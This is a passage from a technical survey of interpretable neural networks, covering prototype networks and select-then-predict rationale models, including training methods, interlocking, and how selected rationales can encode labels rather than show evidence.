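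Some of this gap may come from misplaced heat maps. A participant may have rejected a match because the outline missed the pixels that had produced the score. Neither study separates this error from a real difference between the network's similarity scores and people's judgments of similarity. The JPEG experiment avoids this problem because it compares scores for two versions of the same photograph.

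### Whether a misread explanation is faithful

A defender of prototype networks can reply that when people see no likeness, the explanation is implausible but still faithful, because the network did compute the similarity score and use it to make the prediction. Nauta and colleagues themselves call intrinsically interpretable models "faithful by design".

They add, however, that a user should be able to reproduce the model's decision from the input and the explanation. Someone who thinks the prototype means webbed feet will wrongly expect a low score for a bird with red feet that are not webbed. Hoffmann and colleagues similarly argue that two people can explain their judgements to each other by pointing at similar things only if they find them similar for the same reasons.

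The two sides partly have different explanations in mind. A list of scores is a faithful explanation because those scores produced the prediction. But users also see two pictures and are told that one looks like the other, which suggests that the resemblance they see explains the high score. In the JPEG experiment, the pictures were unfaithful because they suggested that the score came from the bird's appearance, when much of it came from the compression.

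Another experiment by Davoodi and colleagues shows that results depend heavily on what users have to predict. Participants saw the ten strongest prototypes for a photograph, each with a class number and a confidence score, and guessed which class the network had chosen. They were right 96.01% of the time for ProtoPNet, 92.86% for TesNet, and only 48.77% for ProtoPool, whose prototypes belong to several classes. The experiment used only photographs for which the top ten prototypes gave the same prediction as the full set. More importantly, participants could succeed by adding up the confidence scores for each class number without looking at the pictures.

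*EPIC* (2025) describes a test in which this shortcut would not work. Participants see one explanation for each of the network's top two classes and say which class it chose. The paper lists an accuracy of 51.5% for ProtoPNet on CUB, which is not significantly better than guessing. People can apparently follow the predictor g, which adds up the scores, but cannot tell from the pictures what the extractor e will score highly.

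Hoffmann and colleagues' condition may still be too strict. A user doesn't have to share the network's measure of similarity if they can learn what it is. Someone who knows that a prototype matches anything red, whatever its shape, can predict its scores.

### Labels, more examples, feedback and memory

Nauta and colleagues proposed adding their importance scores to each prototype as text, so the red feet would come with a note that hue matters most. This is the most direct way to address misreading, and it works with any prototype network without retraining. But a separate procedure produces the labels after training, so they are post hoc explanations of a built-in explanation. The researchers did not test whether the labels help people predict the network's behavior.

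A simpler remedy, used by ProtoConcepts and PIP-Net, is to show several examples of each prototype. If ten patches all contain red feet of different shapes, the user can work out that they share a colour. In *DisParQ* (2026), Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues showed 120 people a prototype's patches and asked which of four regions in a new image corresponded to it. Participants chose correctly 60% of the time for PIP-Net and 69% for DisParQ, the researchers' own network, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

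DisParQ learns its 1,024 prototypes without class labels and assigns each image patch to exactly one of them. Its better score fits the idea that training to separate classes contributes to the gap between what the network and people find similar, although the two networks differ in other ways too. People still chose the wrong region almost a third of the time. The network also uses information that the prototypes don't contain. Each prototype comes with a code for how the part looks in the particular image, and removing these codes lowered accuracy by 12.2 percentage points.

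More examples can also reveal that a prototype has no single meaning. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, let users repair such prototypes with YoursProtoP, a system based on PIP-Net. If a prototype's patches include both heads and wings, the user sorts them into two groups. The system copies the prototype and its final-layer weights, then trains one version on each group while the rest of the network stays fixed. Finally, it briefly retrains the final-layer weights of those two prototypes.

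They tested this on 54 people, 18 for each of three datasets. Each person saw ten prototypes that an automatic search had flagged as mixed:

| Dataset | Prototypes judged inconsistent | Judged more consistent after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 91.7% | 88.3% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% |
| Cats and dogs | 70.6% | 80.4% |

The work took 6 to 10 minutes on average. In a separate test on CUB with automatic splitting, the share of a prototype's patches that showed its most common body part rose from 0.84 to 0.90, and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. On a synthetic dataset, accuracy fell as the number of splits increased.

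The ratings are encouraging, but participants were judging the results of their own sorting, and nobody tested whether they could predict the network better afterwards. On the cats and dogs, two users agreed on how to sort the patches only about half the time, possibly because some prototypes mixed more than two things. Splitting also does not help when a prototype always matches the same body part but does so because of compression or another property the user does not notice.

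The most recent proposal, *Engram Memory Network* (Kim and Ha, 2026), replaces prototypes of parts with whole training images. It stores 2,000 of these, chosen at random, with their labels. The network encodes a new image and compares it with the stored ones, then blends the closest matches into its internal representation and repeats this 24 times. It predicts the class from the stored labels, weighted by how strongly each image was activated, and shows the user the three most active images. It also has to reconstruct the new image from the final representation, which Kim and Ha expected to favour stored images that resemble it.

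Kim and Ha scored the results with LPIPS and DISTS, two automatic measures designed to approximate human judgements of visual similarity. On average over five datasets, the retrieved images were 17.06% closer to the new image than those of the best earlier network. For the CUB birds, the improvement was only about 5%. They acknowledge that human judgements would be the ideal test and say they used automatic measures for practical reasons. These measures cannot show that people see the likeness, or that seeing it helps them predict what the network will do.

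The gain may also partly reflect poorly trained competing models, since ProtoPNet identified only 22.4% of the CUB birds in Kim and Ha's tests, compared with 76–84% in other studies. Removing the reconstruction goal left the similarity measures almost unchanged on CIFAR-10, while enlarging the memory from 200 images to 5,000 improved LPIPS from 0.575 to 0.534. The network also retrieves whole images, as PrototypeDL did, so the user must again guess which of two photographs' many shared features led the network to match them.

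## Select-then-predict models: how a rationale is chosen and used

In a select-then-predict model, the extractor e chooses a part of the input, called the rationale, and the predictor g receives only that part.

### Choosing words from a review

The design for text comes from Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. Their extractor reads the whole review, gives each word a probability, and uses it to draw a yes or no. The predictor then computes a rating from the words marked yes. Nobody tells the network which words matter, since training uses only reviews and their ratings. It minimises the average of

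(ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

where ŷ is the predicted rating, y is the true one, and zₜ is 1 if the extractor selects word t and 0 if it does not. The λ₁ term penalises length by counting the selected words. The λ₂ term penalises scattered choices by counting the switches between selected and unselected words.

Take the review "Lovely amber colour but it tastes thin", whose writer rated the beer's appearance at 0.9 out of 1. With λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.02, a model might have these costs:

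| Words selected | Predicted rating | Squared error | Length penalty | Scatter penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.9 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Lovely amber colour | 0.9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Lovely, colour | 0.9 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Lovely | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| tastes thin | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

"Lovely amber colour" has the lowest total loss. Leaving out "amber" would lower the length penalty by 0.01 but raise the switching penalty by 0.04, and "Lovely" alone predicts the rating less well. Without the penalties, the extractor could select the whole review, which would make the model an ordinary classifier.

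Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, say the design provides "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. The guarantee holds for the predictor, which never receives "tastes thin", but not for the whole model. The extractor reads those words before choosing, so they can influence the selection, and in some models the selection itself signals the label.

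Lei and colleagues tested their model on reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, which rate each beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste separately. For about 1,000 reviews, people had labelled which aspect each sentence discussed. When the model selected 14% of the words to predict the appearance rating, 96.3% of those words came from sentences about appearance. With 7% of the words selected, the figures were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. Selecting the words with the highest attention weights instead gave 80.6% for appearance, 88.4% for smell and 65.3% for palate.

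This measure is lenient because any word in the right sentence counts as correct, even "the", and the model isn't penalized for missing most of the sentence. Lei and colleagues also made the task easier by training on subsets of reviews in which the ratings were less correlated. Beers that look good tend to get high ratings for everything else, so words about taste can otherwise predict the appearance rating.

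### Training through a yes-or-no choice

Neural networks normally learn from gradients, which measure how the loss changes when each parameter changes slightly. A yes-or-no choice blocks these gradients. If the extractor has already selected "amber" and its probability for the word rises from 0.60 to 0.61, the word stays selected. The predictor receives the same words and the loss stays the same, so the gradient is zero. The average loss over all possible selections does change smoothly, but a review of 145 words, the average length in the beer data, has about 4 × 10⁴³ possible selections, which is too many to average over.

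Lei and colleagues estimated the gradient of this average from a few random selections. If p(z | x) is the probability that the extractor makes selection z for review x, then

∇E[cost(z)] = E[cost(z) ∇log p(z | x)]

The right-hand side needs only the loss for each sampled selection and the slope of its log-probability, which are both easy to compute. In the example, the loss for "tastes thin" has eight times the weight of the loss for "Lovely amber colour", so training moves the extractor away from "tastes thin". This method, called REINFORCE, gives estimates that are correct on average but noisy, because a single loss value scores all the choices in a selection together.

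Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the yes or no with a number between 0 and 1 that is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. They draw it from a distribution they call HardKuma, in three steps:

k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = −0.1 + 1.2k

h = min(1, max(0, t))

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and the extractor computes a and b for each word. The second step stretches the range of k to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and the third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With a = b = 0.5, values for u of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give an h of 0, about 0.58 and 1. Because all the randomness is in u, gradients can pass through h to a and b wherever the third step leaves t unchanged. The probability that h is exactly 0 has a simple formula, which lets the designer set a target for how much text the model selects.

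On the beer reviews, HardKuma raised precision to 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate while selecting about as many words as before. But when the most likely value for a word is between 0 and 1, the trained model passes the word on at partial strength, so a highlighted word may have contributed very little to the prediction.

Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax, which has become the standard method, keeps the choice binary. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, give each word one score for selection, Z₁, and one for rejection, Z₀. They add random noise, G₁ and G₀, and compute

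S = exp((Z₁ + G₁)/τ) / [exp((Z₀ + G₀)/τ) + exp((Z₁ + G₁)/τ)]

The predictor receives the word if S is above 0.5. To compute the gradient, however, training treats this yes-or-no choice as if it were S, which changes smoothly. The gradient is therefore an approximation, and its accuracy depends on the temperature τ. If the score for selecting the word is 1 higher than the score for leaving it out after noise is added, S is 0.55 at τ = 5 and almost exactly 1 at τ = 0.1. Low temperatures bring S closer to the yes-or-no choice but make the gradients noisier, so Dai and Goebel start at 5 and gradually lower τ to 0.1.

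### What joint training looks for

All three methods train the extractor and predictor together, usually under the maximum mutual information criterion. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines this as choosing the rationale Z that maximises I(Y; Z), its mutual information with the label Y, subject to constraints such as a length limit. The selection cannot affect H(Y), the initial uncertainty about the label, so maximising I(Y; Z) is the same as minimising H(Y | Z), the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. Classifiers are usually trained to minimise cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, and H(Y | Z) is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor can reach from Z. An extractor that minimises the best possible predictor's cross-entropy therefore also maximises mutual information.

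The criterion favors any text that predicts the label. Chang and colleagues describe a text with three parts that all correlate strongly with the label, although people would accept only one of them as an explanation. The criterion provides no basis for choosing that part over the other two. This is why Lei and colleagues had to weaken the correlations in the beer data.

It also does little to make the extractor find all the evidence. Liu and colleagues use the example "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much." Either half shows that the review is favourable, so adding the other half hardly reduces uncertainty about the label. To test this, they took the words people had marked as evidence about a beer's aroma and replaced some with random words from the rest of the review. Once marked words made up more than about 60% of the selection, adding more of them improved a trained predictor's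 accuracy much more slowly.

Their remedy is to train the extractor on a different goal. The predictor first converts the selected words into a list of numbers, whose overall magnitude tends to be large when the words contain features the predictor has learned to use and close to zero otherwise. The extractor learns to select words that maximize this magnitude, while the predictor still learns to predict the label. The selections then matched human ones better on all four text datasets, and combining the new goal with the original one did better still.

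### Training the two parts separately

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem of passing gradients through hard choices. Its method, FRESH, first trains an ordinary classifier on the full texts. A post hoc method, such as attention weights or gradients, then scores how important each word was to that classifier. FRESH keeps either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring unbroken passage, and trains a new predictor on these snippets alone.

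The importance scores do not have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the final prediction comes from a new predictor that sees only the snippet. This gives the same guarantee as joint training and has the same limit. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH cannot readily explain why it selected a particular snippet or how the predictor uses it. With separate training, the extractor gets no feedback from the final predictor, so the two cannot adapt to each other, but the extractor also never learns which words would have helped that predictor most.

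Jain and colleagues compared the methods on five datasets, using the pretrained language model BERT and its variants as the underlying networks. The table shows prediction scores (macro F1, where 1 is perfect) for whichever style of selection scored higher, scattered words or an unbroken passage. For FRESH, the scores also use the better of two importance measures, which gives FRESH a slight advantage.

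| Dataset | Text kept | Full text | Joint, REINFORCE | Joint, HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | not reported | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

FRESH was also more consistent. Across random seeds, REINFORCE with unbroken passages scored from 0.49 to 0.83 on sentences from film reviews, while FRESH with attention scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. Both jointly trained models tended to select either everything or nothing, so the researchers had to cap the length of the models' selections. The switch to BERT may partly explain HardKuma's poor results, since Jain and colleagues suspect that blanking out words disrupts the training of such networks.

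Human readers also tried to guess the label from the selected words alone. For film reviews, they were right 92% of the time with unbroken passages from FRESH, 88% with those from the REINFORCE model, and 84% with random passages of the same length. Film reviews repeat their verdict so often that almost any third of the text reveals it, so correct guesses are weak evidence that the passage was well chosen.

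### Comparing selections with human ones

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gathers seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. The texts range from sentence pairs averaging 16 words to medical articles averaging 4,761. People agreed well on what to mark, with scores from 0.62 to 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the original annotators marked only enough evidence to justify the label, so DeYoung and colleagues had people mark all the evidence in some of the test texts.

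A common way to compare a model's selection with the human one is the F1 score for words,

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

where precision P is the share of selected words that people marked, and recall R is the share of marked words that the model selected. If a model selects four words, people marked six, and three are in both sets, then P is 0.75, R is 0.5 and F1 is 0.6. Unlike the measure used for the early beer results, this score penalises missing evidence.

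Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) report scores for Lei and colleagues' design in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*. Each method selected as many words as people had marked. On ERASER's film reviews, the design scored 0.51, compared with 0.37 for LIME and 0.31 for random words. On scientific abstracts about invasive species, it scored 0.27, the same as LIME and little better than the 0.22 for random words. Its predictions were also less accurate than an ordinary classifier's on both datasets. Brinner and Zarrieß's own model scored 0.54 and 0.42 without losing accuracy, but it predicts from the full text, so unlike Lei and colleagues' design, it doesn't guarantee that the predictor saw only the rationale.

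These scores measure plausibility, and Dai and Goebel object to treating them as the goal. Suppose a model diagnoses cancer from the name of the hospital because its training data were biased. A rationale containing only that name scores zero against a doctor's markings, even though it is what the user needs to know. They prefer to measure how accurately a model predicts from a rationale of fixed length. This avoids the need for human markings, but a high score does not show that the rationale contains evidence a person could recognise.

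### Images, tables and graphs

The design works for any input that can be divided into parts. For example, Dai and Goebel divide each image into 196 square patches, and the extractor selects which ones the predictor receives.

For tabular data, the extractor selects columns. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes L2X, whose extractor picks a fixed number k of features for each input. During training, it draws k Gumbel-Softmax samples, each favouring one feature, and keeps each feature's largest value across the samples. In one of the paper's synthetic tables, the first column determines whether columns 2–5 or columns 6–9 affect the label, so no single list of important columns would describe every row. L2X has the architecture of a select-then-predict model, but its inventors built it as a post hoc method. It learns to predict the output of an existing model, which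 still uses every feature.

A fixed k works poorly if some inputs need more evidence than others. INVASE, by Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), lets the number of selected features vary between inputs. It has an extractor, a predictor and a third network, the baseline, which helps train the extractor.

For graphs, the extractor selects a subgraph. Liu and colleagues applied Lei and colleagues' design to synthetic graphs whose class depends on a small pattern of connected nodes. The model selected about 20% of the nodes in each graph and classified 95.2% of the graphs correctly, but its F1 score for finding the pattern was only 36.4 out of 100. Liu and colleagues' own training objective raised the score to 40.2. The nodes that determine each graph's class are known exactly, so differences in human judgement cannot explain the low score.

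### How a poor selection locks itself in

One cause of bad selections is interlocking, a trap in joint training that Yu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. It can occur even when the extractor signals nothing to the predictor.

Suppose every beer review has two sentences. The first describes the colour, which is a good guide to the appearance rating, and the second describes the glass, which is a poorer one. The extractor may select one sentence. By bad luck, it starts out selecting the glass, so the predictor learns to get what it can from descriptions of glasses. If the extractor now tries the colour sentence, the predictor has never learned what "amber" implies and makes a large error. The extractor therefore goes back to the glass, and the predictor becomes still more specialised. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with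 losses like these:

| Extractor selects | Loss if predictor has learned from colour | Loss if predictor has learned from glass |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 10 |
| Glass | 20 | 2 |

The lowest possible loss is 1, but an extractor and predictor that have settled on the glass have a loss of 2. Changing only the extractor raises the loss to 10, and changing only the predictor raises it to 20.

The trap remains even if the predictor adapts perfectly to every change in the extractor. Let π be the probability that the extractor selects the colour sentence. Any fixed predictor's average loss is linear in π. With the numbers above, it is 20 − 19π for the predictor that learned from colour and 2 + 8π for the one that learned from glass. If these are the only two predictors, the best available loss is the lower of the two lines. It rises from 2 at π = 0 to about 7.3 at π = 2/3, then falls to 1 at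 π = 1. An extractor that starts below 2/3 and moves in small steps that reduce the loss will end up at π = 0, always selecting the glass.

Yu and colleagues prove that this best available loss is concave in the extractor's selection probabilities. Between any two corners, where the extractor always makes the same choice, the loss therefore never falls below the straight line joining them. As a result, training can get stuck at any corner. Better gradient estimates would not help, because the true gradient points the wrong way.

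A2R addresses this by adding a second predictor that receives every sentence, weighted by the extractor's probabilities. As long as the colour sentence has some weight, this predictor can learn to use it. Under certain assumptions, its loss is convex, so training has no separate low points to get stuck in. By itself, this predictor would provide a poor explanation, since mixing both sentences usually gives the lowest loss. A2R therefore trains the extractor to help both predictors and to keep their predictions close together, and discards the second predictor after training.

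Later results for A2R are mixed. Liu and colleagues cite scores for BERT models on beer reviews in which A2R raised the F1 score for matching human selections from 25.2 to 34.3 for appearance and from 32.0 to 41.2 for aroma. In Brinner and Zarrieß's tests, A2R matched human selections slightly less well than Lei and colleagues' design on both datasets, and its prediction score on the scientific abstracts was 0.65, compared with 0.75 for that design. FRESH avoids the trap differently, by finishing its extractor before the final predictor starts to learn.

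### Learning from a better extractor

Dai and Goebel describe the same difficulty as a "chicken and egg" problem, and found that it was worse for smaller networks. On CIFAR-10, restricting the predictor to about 15% of the patches lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points for their largest network and 17 for their smallest. They therefore used distillation, training small select-then-predict models (students) to imitate a large one. Each student learns from the true labels and from the large model's selection probabilities and predictions. The table gives accuracies for students that used about 15% of an image or 10% of a review. The CIFAR-100 accuracies are for its 20 broad classes.

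| Dataset | Student | Whole input | Rationale only | Rationale only, with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 98.1% | 88.9% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny | 96.8% | 79.7% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small | 94.4% | 77.9% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny | 90.3% | 64.5% | 77.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | Small | 88.9% | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| IMDB film reviews | Mini | 87.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |

On the film reviews, the distilled students did better with a tenth of the text than the same networks did with all of it. But the students had also learned from the large model's predictions, and the full-text networks had not, so this result does not show that short rationales are better than full reviews.

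Distillation gives a small model a better starting point than its own early guesses, which should make interlocking less likely. But it cannot correct a large model that has learned to make poor selections. Dai and Goebel also expect distillation to make it harder for the small model's extractor and predictor to develop a private code, but if the large model already uses one, the small model will learn it.

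## How a selected rationale can carry the answer as a code

Suppose a select-then-predict model sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Its extractor processes the whole review, classifies it, and passes the predictor only a comma if the review is unfavourable or a full stop if it is favourable. The predictor learns which mark goes with which class and labels every review correctly. The example comes from *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* by Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019).

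Suppose an extractor selects a single comma from a review to signal one verdict and a single period to signal the other. This rationale is as short as possible, and the predictor receives nothing else. But almost every review contains both marks, so the presence of either is not evidence for a verdict. The predictor gets the verdict from which mark the extractor selected, and a user who sees the comma learns nothing about the reason for the verdict. Researchers usually call this failure degeneration. "Coded explanation" is more descriptive, because the selection signals the label without showing the evidence.

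### How much room there is for a code

An extractor that selects 10 words from a review of 100 has about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible selections. If each one stands for a different message, the selection can carry

log₂ C(100, 10) ≈ 44 bits

where C(100, 10) is the number of ways to choose 10 items from 100. A two-way label needs one bit. Stricter limits on the rationale still leave plenty of room. The same review has 91 unbroken passages of 10 words, enough for 6.5 bits, and selecting a single word allows 6.6 bits. If the predictor receives the words without their positions, the extractor can no longer signal by position, but it can still signal by its choice of words or punctuation.

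Joint training can even favour a code over real evidence. In the beer review "Lovely amber colour but it tastes thin", selecting the first three words predicted the appearance rating of 0.9 at a total loss of 0.05, the lowest of the selections compared earlier. If the predictor has learned to output 0.9 whenever it receives only the last word of a review, selecting "thin" gives a squared error of 0, a length penalty of 0.01 and a scatter penalty of 0.02, for a total loss of 0.03. This loss is lower because the code uses one word instead of three.

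Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved a general version in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises every extra feature selected, then the best jointly trained model never selects more than one feature. In the proof, the extractor classifies the input, then selects feature 1 for the first class, feature 2 for the second, and so on. The predictor only has to look up which class that feature stands for. If the input doesn't fully determine the label, different selections can stand for different probabilities.

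L2X can encode its answer in the position of the pixels it selects. When it could select only one of the 784 pixels in each MNIST image, it still classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the whole image. The selected pixel's position can identify the digit, since 784 positions allow up to 9.6 bits and ten digits need only 3.3. Its brightness alone cannot separate ten digits this well. Another jointly trained model encoded certain digits, such as 1 and 7, by selecting few pixels or none.

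A selection can also encode just part of the reasoning. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain, using troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If the troponin level is abnormal, a heart scan may be the best guide to the patient's risk, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. An extractor can use the troponin level to select either the scan or the X-ray. The predictor can then apply the rule that matches the selected image, so the troponin level never has to appear in the rationale, although it matters for every patient.

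Jethani and colleagues prove that the best jointly trained model leaves such features out. In three synthetic tables where one column determined which others affected the label, L2X selected that column for only 24–62% of rows and INVASE for 38–47%. They attribute even these selections to INVASE's incomplete training and to L2X sometimes being allowed to select more columns than it needed.

### Signs of codes in trained text models

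The name "degeneration" comes from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019). They trained Lei and colleagues' design on sentences about the appearance of beers and found that it mostly selected colour words, such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most descriptions of a beer's appearance begin with its colour. Yu and colleagues concluded that the extractor had divided the colour words into two groups, one for each label. The evidence is only suggestive, because colour is a real part of a beer's appearance. The model also reached only 76.4% accuracy, while a perfect code would have matched the 82.3% of a classifier that read everything.

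In their second, more convincing experiment, they also gave the extractor the label that a full-text classifier had predicted for the review. With 10% of the words selected, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.1%, close to the 87.6% achieved with the full text. But the share of selected words that matched human markings fell from 86.1% to 68.4%, as one would expect if the selection had started to carry the label.

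Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for codes by training a separate network to predict a model's decision from the pattern of selected and unselected positions, without seeing the words. The table shows how often this network's predictions were correct. Dashes mark cases in which training failed.

| Dataset | Chance | Joint, REINFORCE | Joint, HardKuma | FRESH |
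|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50.0% | 69.1% | – | 54.2% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 50.0% | 59.7% | 62.8% | 52.2% |
| Electronics reviews | 50.0% | 60.8% | – | 58.4% |
| News topics | 25.0% | 41.4% | 42.4% | 35.4% |
| Medical trials | 33.3% | 33.5% | – | 38.9% |
| Newsgroup posts | 5.0% | – | 9.5% | 11.1% |

Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not prove that the predictors used the pattern, and the FRESH results support their caution. FRESH trains its two parts separately, so they cannot develop a code, yet its patterns also predict the decisions better than chance. Some of the signal must therefore come from something other than a code. For example, the pattern reveals how long the text is, and evidence for one label may tend to come earlier than evidence for the other. The gap of 15 percentage points between REINFORCE and FRESH on film reviews is harder to explain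 without a code. In another test, the numbers of commas, full stops, capital letters and similar features in the rationale predicted the decision better than the same counts for the full text did.

The clearest report of codes in ordinary training is in an appendix to *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* by Plyler and Chi (2025). Their models selected one sentence from each beer, hotel, restaurant or headphone review. Degeneration occurred "in most cases" and usually depended on position. Eventually, the extractor picked a review's opening sentence if the review belonged to one class and a later sentence if it belonged to the other. Plyler and Chi therefore saved copies of each model during training and discarded those that selected sentences from clearly different positions for the two classes. Their published results therefore come from models that had not yet developed an obvious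 positional code, though a code based on words would have passed this filter.

### Real evidence chosen for a hidden reason

A rationale can mislead even when it contains real evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The model wrongly labels the review negative because it has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. If the word were "Hawaii", the label would be positive. But the designers trained the extractor to imitate human rationales, and people would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so the extractor selects "disappointed" instead. The predictor then gives the same negative label based on a word that people would accept as a reason.

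A user would readily accept "disappointed" as a rationale, unlike an arbitrary signal such as a comma. That makes the failure worse, because the user would think the model had merely misread one word. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the actual order as predict, select, predict. The extractor makes the first prediction internally, where nobody sees it.

One remedy is for the model to predict explicitly from the full text, select some words, and then check that it makes the same prediction from those words alone. This loses no accuracy and stops the extractor from determining the prediction. But it gives up the main guarantee of select-then-predict models, because every word can now affect the prediction. The user learns that the selected words support the decision, but other words may have caused it.

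### Why training has no reason to avoid codes

The most precise result concerns self-explaining graph networks whose extractors select nodes. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, consider graphs that all contain the same few nodes, z₁ to z_m, one for each class. They call these nodes an anchor set. Because the nodes are in every graph, their presence cannot distinguish the classes. Let φ(G) be the true label of a graph G, and let

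e(G) = z_φ(G)  and  g(z_y) = y

The extractor determines the label and selects the node assigned to it, and the predictor maps that node back to the label. Azzolin and colleagues prove that five networks (GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN) can reach optimal risk this way. Risk is the average loss over all the graphs the network could receive, including any penalties on the explanation. The proof assumes that the graph fully determines its label, that every node's score marks it as either fully relevant or irrelevant, and that the explanation contains at least one node.

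In one example, each graph contains varying numbers of red and blue nodes, plus an unconnected green node and an unconnected violet node. The label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The predictor outputs "positive" for violet and "negative" for green. Accuracy is perfect, but the explanation never includes a red or blue node.

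SMGNN's loss has three parts: the prediction error, a penalty proportional to the share of nodes selected, and a penalty for scores between 0 and 1. In a graph with 45 blue nodes, 40 red, one green and one violet, the coded explanation selects one node, a share of 1/87, and the other two parts of the loss are zero. Since the explanation cannot be empty, no explanation has a lower loss. Selecting all the red and blue nodes would show the user the real evidence, but it would raise the share to 85/87. GSAT's penalty has a different formula, but each selected node adds the same amount, so one node is again the minimum.

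The loss would be equally low if the network selected one blue node for a blue majority and one red node otherwise, as long as every graph had both colours. A user would probably find that explanation sensible, but it would be just as much a code, since a single blue node is no evidence that blue is in the majority. Green and violet could also swap roles without affecting the loss, so two equally good networks could give the same explanation for opposite labels.

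Azzolin and colleagues extend the result to groups of nodes that appear in only some of the graphs. If every graph contains an uninformative group assigned to its class, and these groups are no larger than the true evidence, a coded explanation does at least as well as the true one on the training objective. Codes therefore differ from interlocking, where the extractor and predictor get stuck at a higher loss than necessary. A better training algorithm could escape interlocking, but replacing a code with the true explanation would not improve the objective.

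The theorem shows that coded explanations are among the best solutions, but not how often training finds them. Azzolin and colleagues also deliberately planted such explanations in three kinds of network, which lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points.

Codes also arose unprompted when the researchers trained the networks in the usual way, with settings that encouraged small explanations. On the coloured graphs, SMGNN reached 98.9% accuracy while highlighting green and violet nodes. DIR, which the theorem does not cover, also highlighted green and violet nodes. It keeps a fixed share of the nodes, and when the researchers reduced that share from 50% to 1%, its accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 98.0%. At 1% it kept only one or two nodes, which cannot show which colour has the majority, so the selection must have carried the answer.

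Results on other data varied. For images of digits converted to graphs, SMGNN highlighted parts of the background and GSAT highlighted the digit itself. For short texts labelled by sentiment, DIR highlighted punctuation and common function words, SMGNN highlighted emotional words, and GSAT selected everything. SMGNN thus produced codes on two datasets and a sensible explanation on a third. The coloured graphs are a particularly hard case because no small set of nodes can be real evidence of a majority, so a network limited to a small set must either encode the answer or get it wrong.

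### Reading the leftover words

Yu and colleagues' defence is a third player, a second predictor that receives only the words the extractor left out. Let L_p be the prediction error from the selected words and L_c the error from the leftover words. The extractor's loss gains the term

max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

where h is the margin by which the leftover words should be less useful. With the comma code, both predictors are almost perfect, so both errors are near zero and the penalty is about h. If the rationale contains the real evidence, L_p might be 0.1 and L_c might be 0.6. With h = 0.4, the penalty is then zero.

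They tested this on sentences about the appearance of beers and on a 19-class task of identifying the relation between two things in a sentence. The table shows the accuracy of predictions made from the selected words and from the leftover words.

| Model | Beer, selected | Beer, leftover | Relations, selected | Relations, leftover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 81.4% | 74.6% | 73.5% | 36.8% |
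| The same with a third player | 82.9% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 30.9% |
| Extractor also given predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% | 75.2% | 56.6% |
| The same with a third player | 85.3% | 73.6% | 76.2% | 29.1% |

The third player helped most where the code was probably strongest, in the models whose extractor received a predicted label. But in the beer reviews, the leftover words still predicted the label with 73.6% accuracy, compared with about 51% when no words were left over. Yu and colleagues prove that a selection is optimal if it is short, is sufficient for the label, and leaves the remaining words less informative by the margin h. The proof does not help when no such selection exists, as in a long review that keeps repeating its verdict.

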